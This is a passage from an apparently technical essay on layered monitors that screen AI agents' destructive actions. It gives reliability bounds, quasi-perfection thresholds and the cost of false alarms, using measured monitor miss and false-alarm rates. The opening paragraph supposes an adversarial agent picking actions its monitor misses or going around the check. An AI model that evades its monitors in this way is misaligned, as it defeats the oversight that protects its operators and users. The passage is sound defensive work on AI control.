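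The argument still holds if the agent works against its overseers. Such an agent might choose only actions that the monitor misses, which would push pA towards 1. But it cannot get past a check that has no fault, so its probability of success is still at most pB, or 5 per cent here. This limit holds only if the 5 per cent includes the chance that the agent can alter the check or go around it.

Nobody knows pA and pB exactly, and an assessor's uncertainty about one may be linked to their uncertainty about the other. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) point out in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand* that a failure of A may suggest that the problem is harder than expected, which should also reduce confidence in B. Suppose the problem is equally likely to be easy, with pA at 0.05 and pB at 0.02, or hard, with pA at 0.15 and pB at 0.18. Both probabilities average 0.1, and multiplying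 the averages gives 0.01. The correct probability that both fail is the average of the two products, 0.014.

The other difficulty concerns testing. A long run without failures could mean that B is perfect, or only that its faults are very rare. Zhao and colleagues found that, on the most cautious assumptions, even endless successful tests need not increase confidence in perfection. They therefore replace perfection with "quasi-perfection", a failure probability so small that B will probably never fail during its working life. For a reactor that might need to shut down twice a year for 50 years, they suggest a threshold of about 1 in 10,000, which gives a 99 per cent chance of no failure. If ε (epsilon) is the threshold and pB is now the chance that B fails to meet it, the bound becomes

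P(both fail) ≤ ε × (1 − pB) + pA × pB

An agent platform that faces 100 destructive commands a year for five years would need a threshold of about 1 in 50,000 for the same 99 per cent chance. Allowing for failures at that rate adds almost nothing to the bound of 1 in 190. It also makes the claim easier to support, because tests can provide evidence that the failure probability is below a threshold in a way that they cannot for perfection.

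### What extra layers cost

Adding a layer that can block an action also adds a way to block harmless ones. ONR gives the mechanical version: fitting more relief valves increases the risk that one of them opens when it should not. If two layers raise false alarms independently at rates f1 and f2, the share of harmless actions that at least one of them stops is

1 − (1 − f1) × (1 − f2)

When the filters' individual rates of wrongly blocking legitimate requests are small, their combined rate is close to the sum. In Darapaneni and colleagues' worked example, based on assumed rates, an input filter and an output filter together wrongly block 4.9 per cent of legitimate requests.

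Yang measured false alarms on 379 harmless actions. Opus raised 16 (4.2 per cent) and Haiku raised 18 (4.7 per cent). If a company's agents proposed 100 harmful actions and 100,000 harmless ones a year, Opus alone would stop about 90 of the harmful actions and 4,200 of the harmless ones at these rates. Adding Haiku would stop about five more harmful actions and up to 4,700 more harmless ones. That is as many as 900 extra false alarms for each additional harmful action stopped.

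The rule layer offers a somewhat better trade-off between catches and false alarms. It would stop about nine of the harmful actions that Opus missed each year. In testing, it raised false alarms on 17 of 246 harmless actions. Each of the four main monitors flagged at most one of those 17, so nearly all the false alarms would be new. At that rate, the rule layer would raise about 6,900 false alarms a year, or up to 740 for each additional harmful action it stopped. Some of the harmless test actions were deliberately confusing, so the false alarm rate in real use may well be lower.

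A layer's miss rate means little without its false-alarm rate, because a monitor can improve one at the expense of the other. In one of Yang's runs, a version of Sonnet missed 38 of the 560 harmful actions and raised 6 false alarms. In a later run, under different test conditions, the same recorded version missed only 21 but raised 76 false alarms, on a fifth of the harmless actions. A developer who claimed credit for the lower miss rate would also have to accept the additional false alarms. If staff loosened the monitor's threshold to reduce interruptions to their work, the credit would no longer be valid.

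Extra alarms also add to the human reviewer's fatigue. A developer who adds a layer that escalates to a reviewer should therefore measure the reviewer's performance again at the new workload before claiming credit for either the layer or the reviewer.
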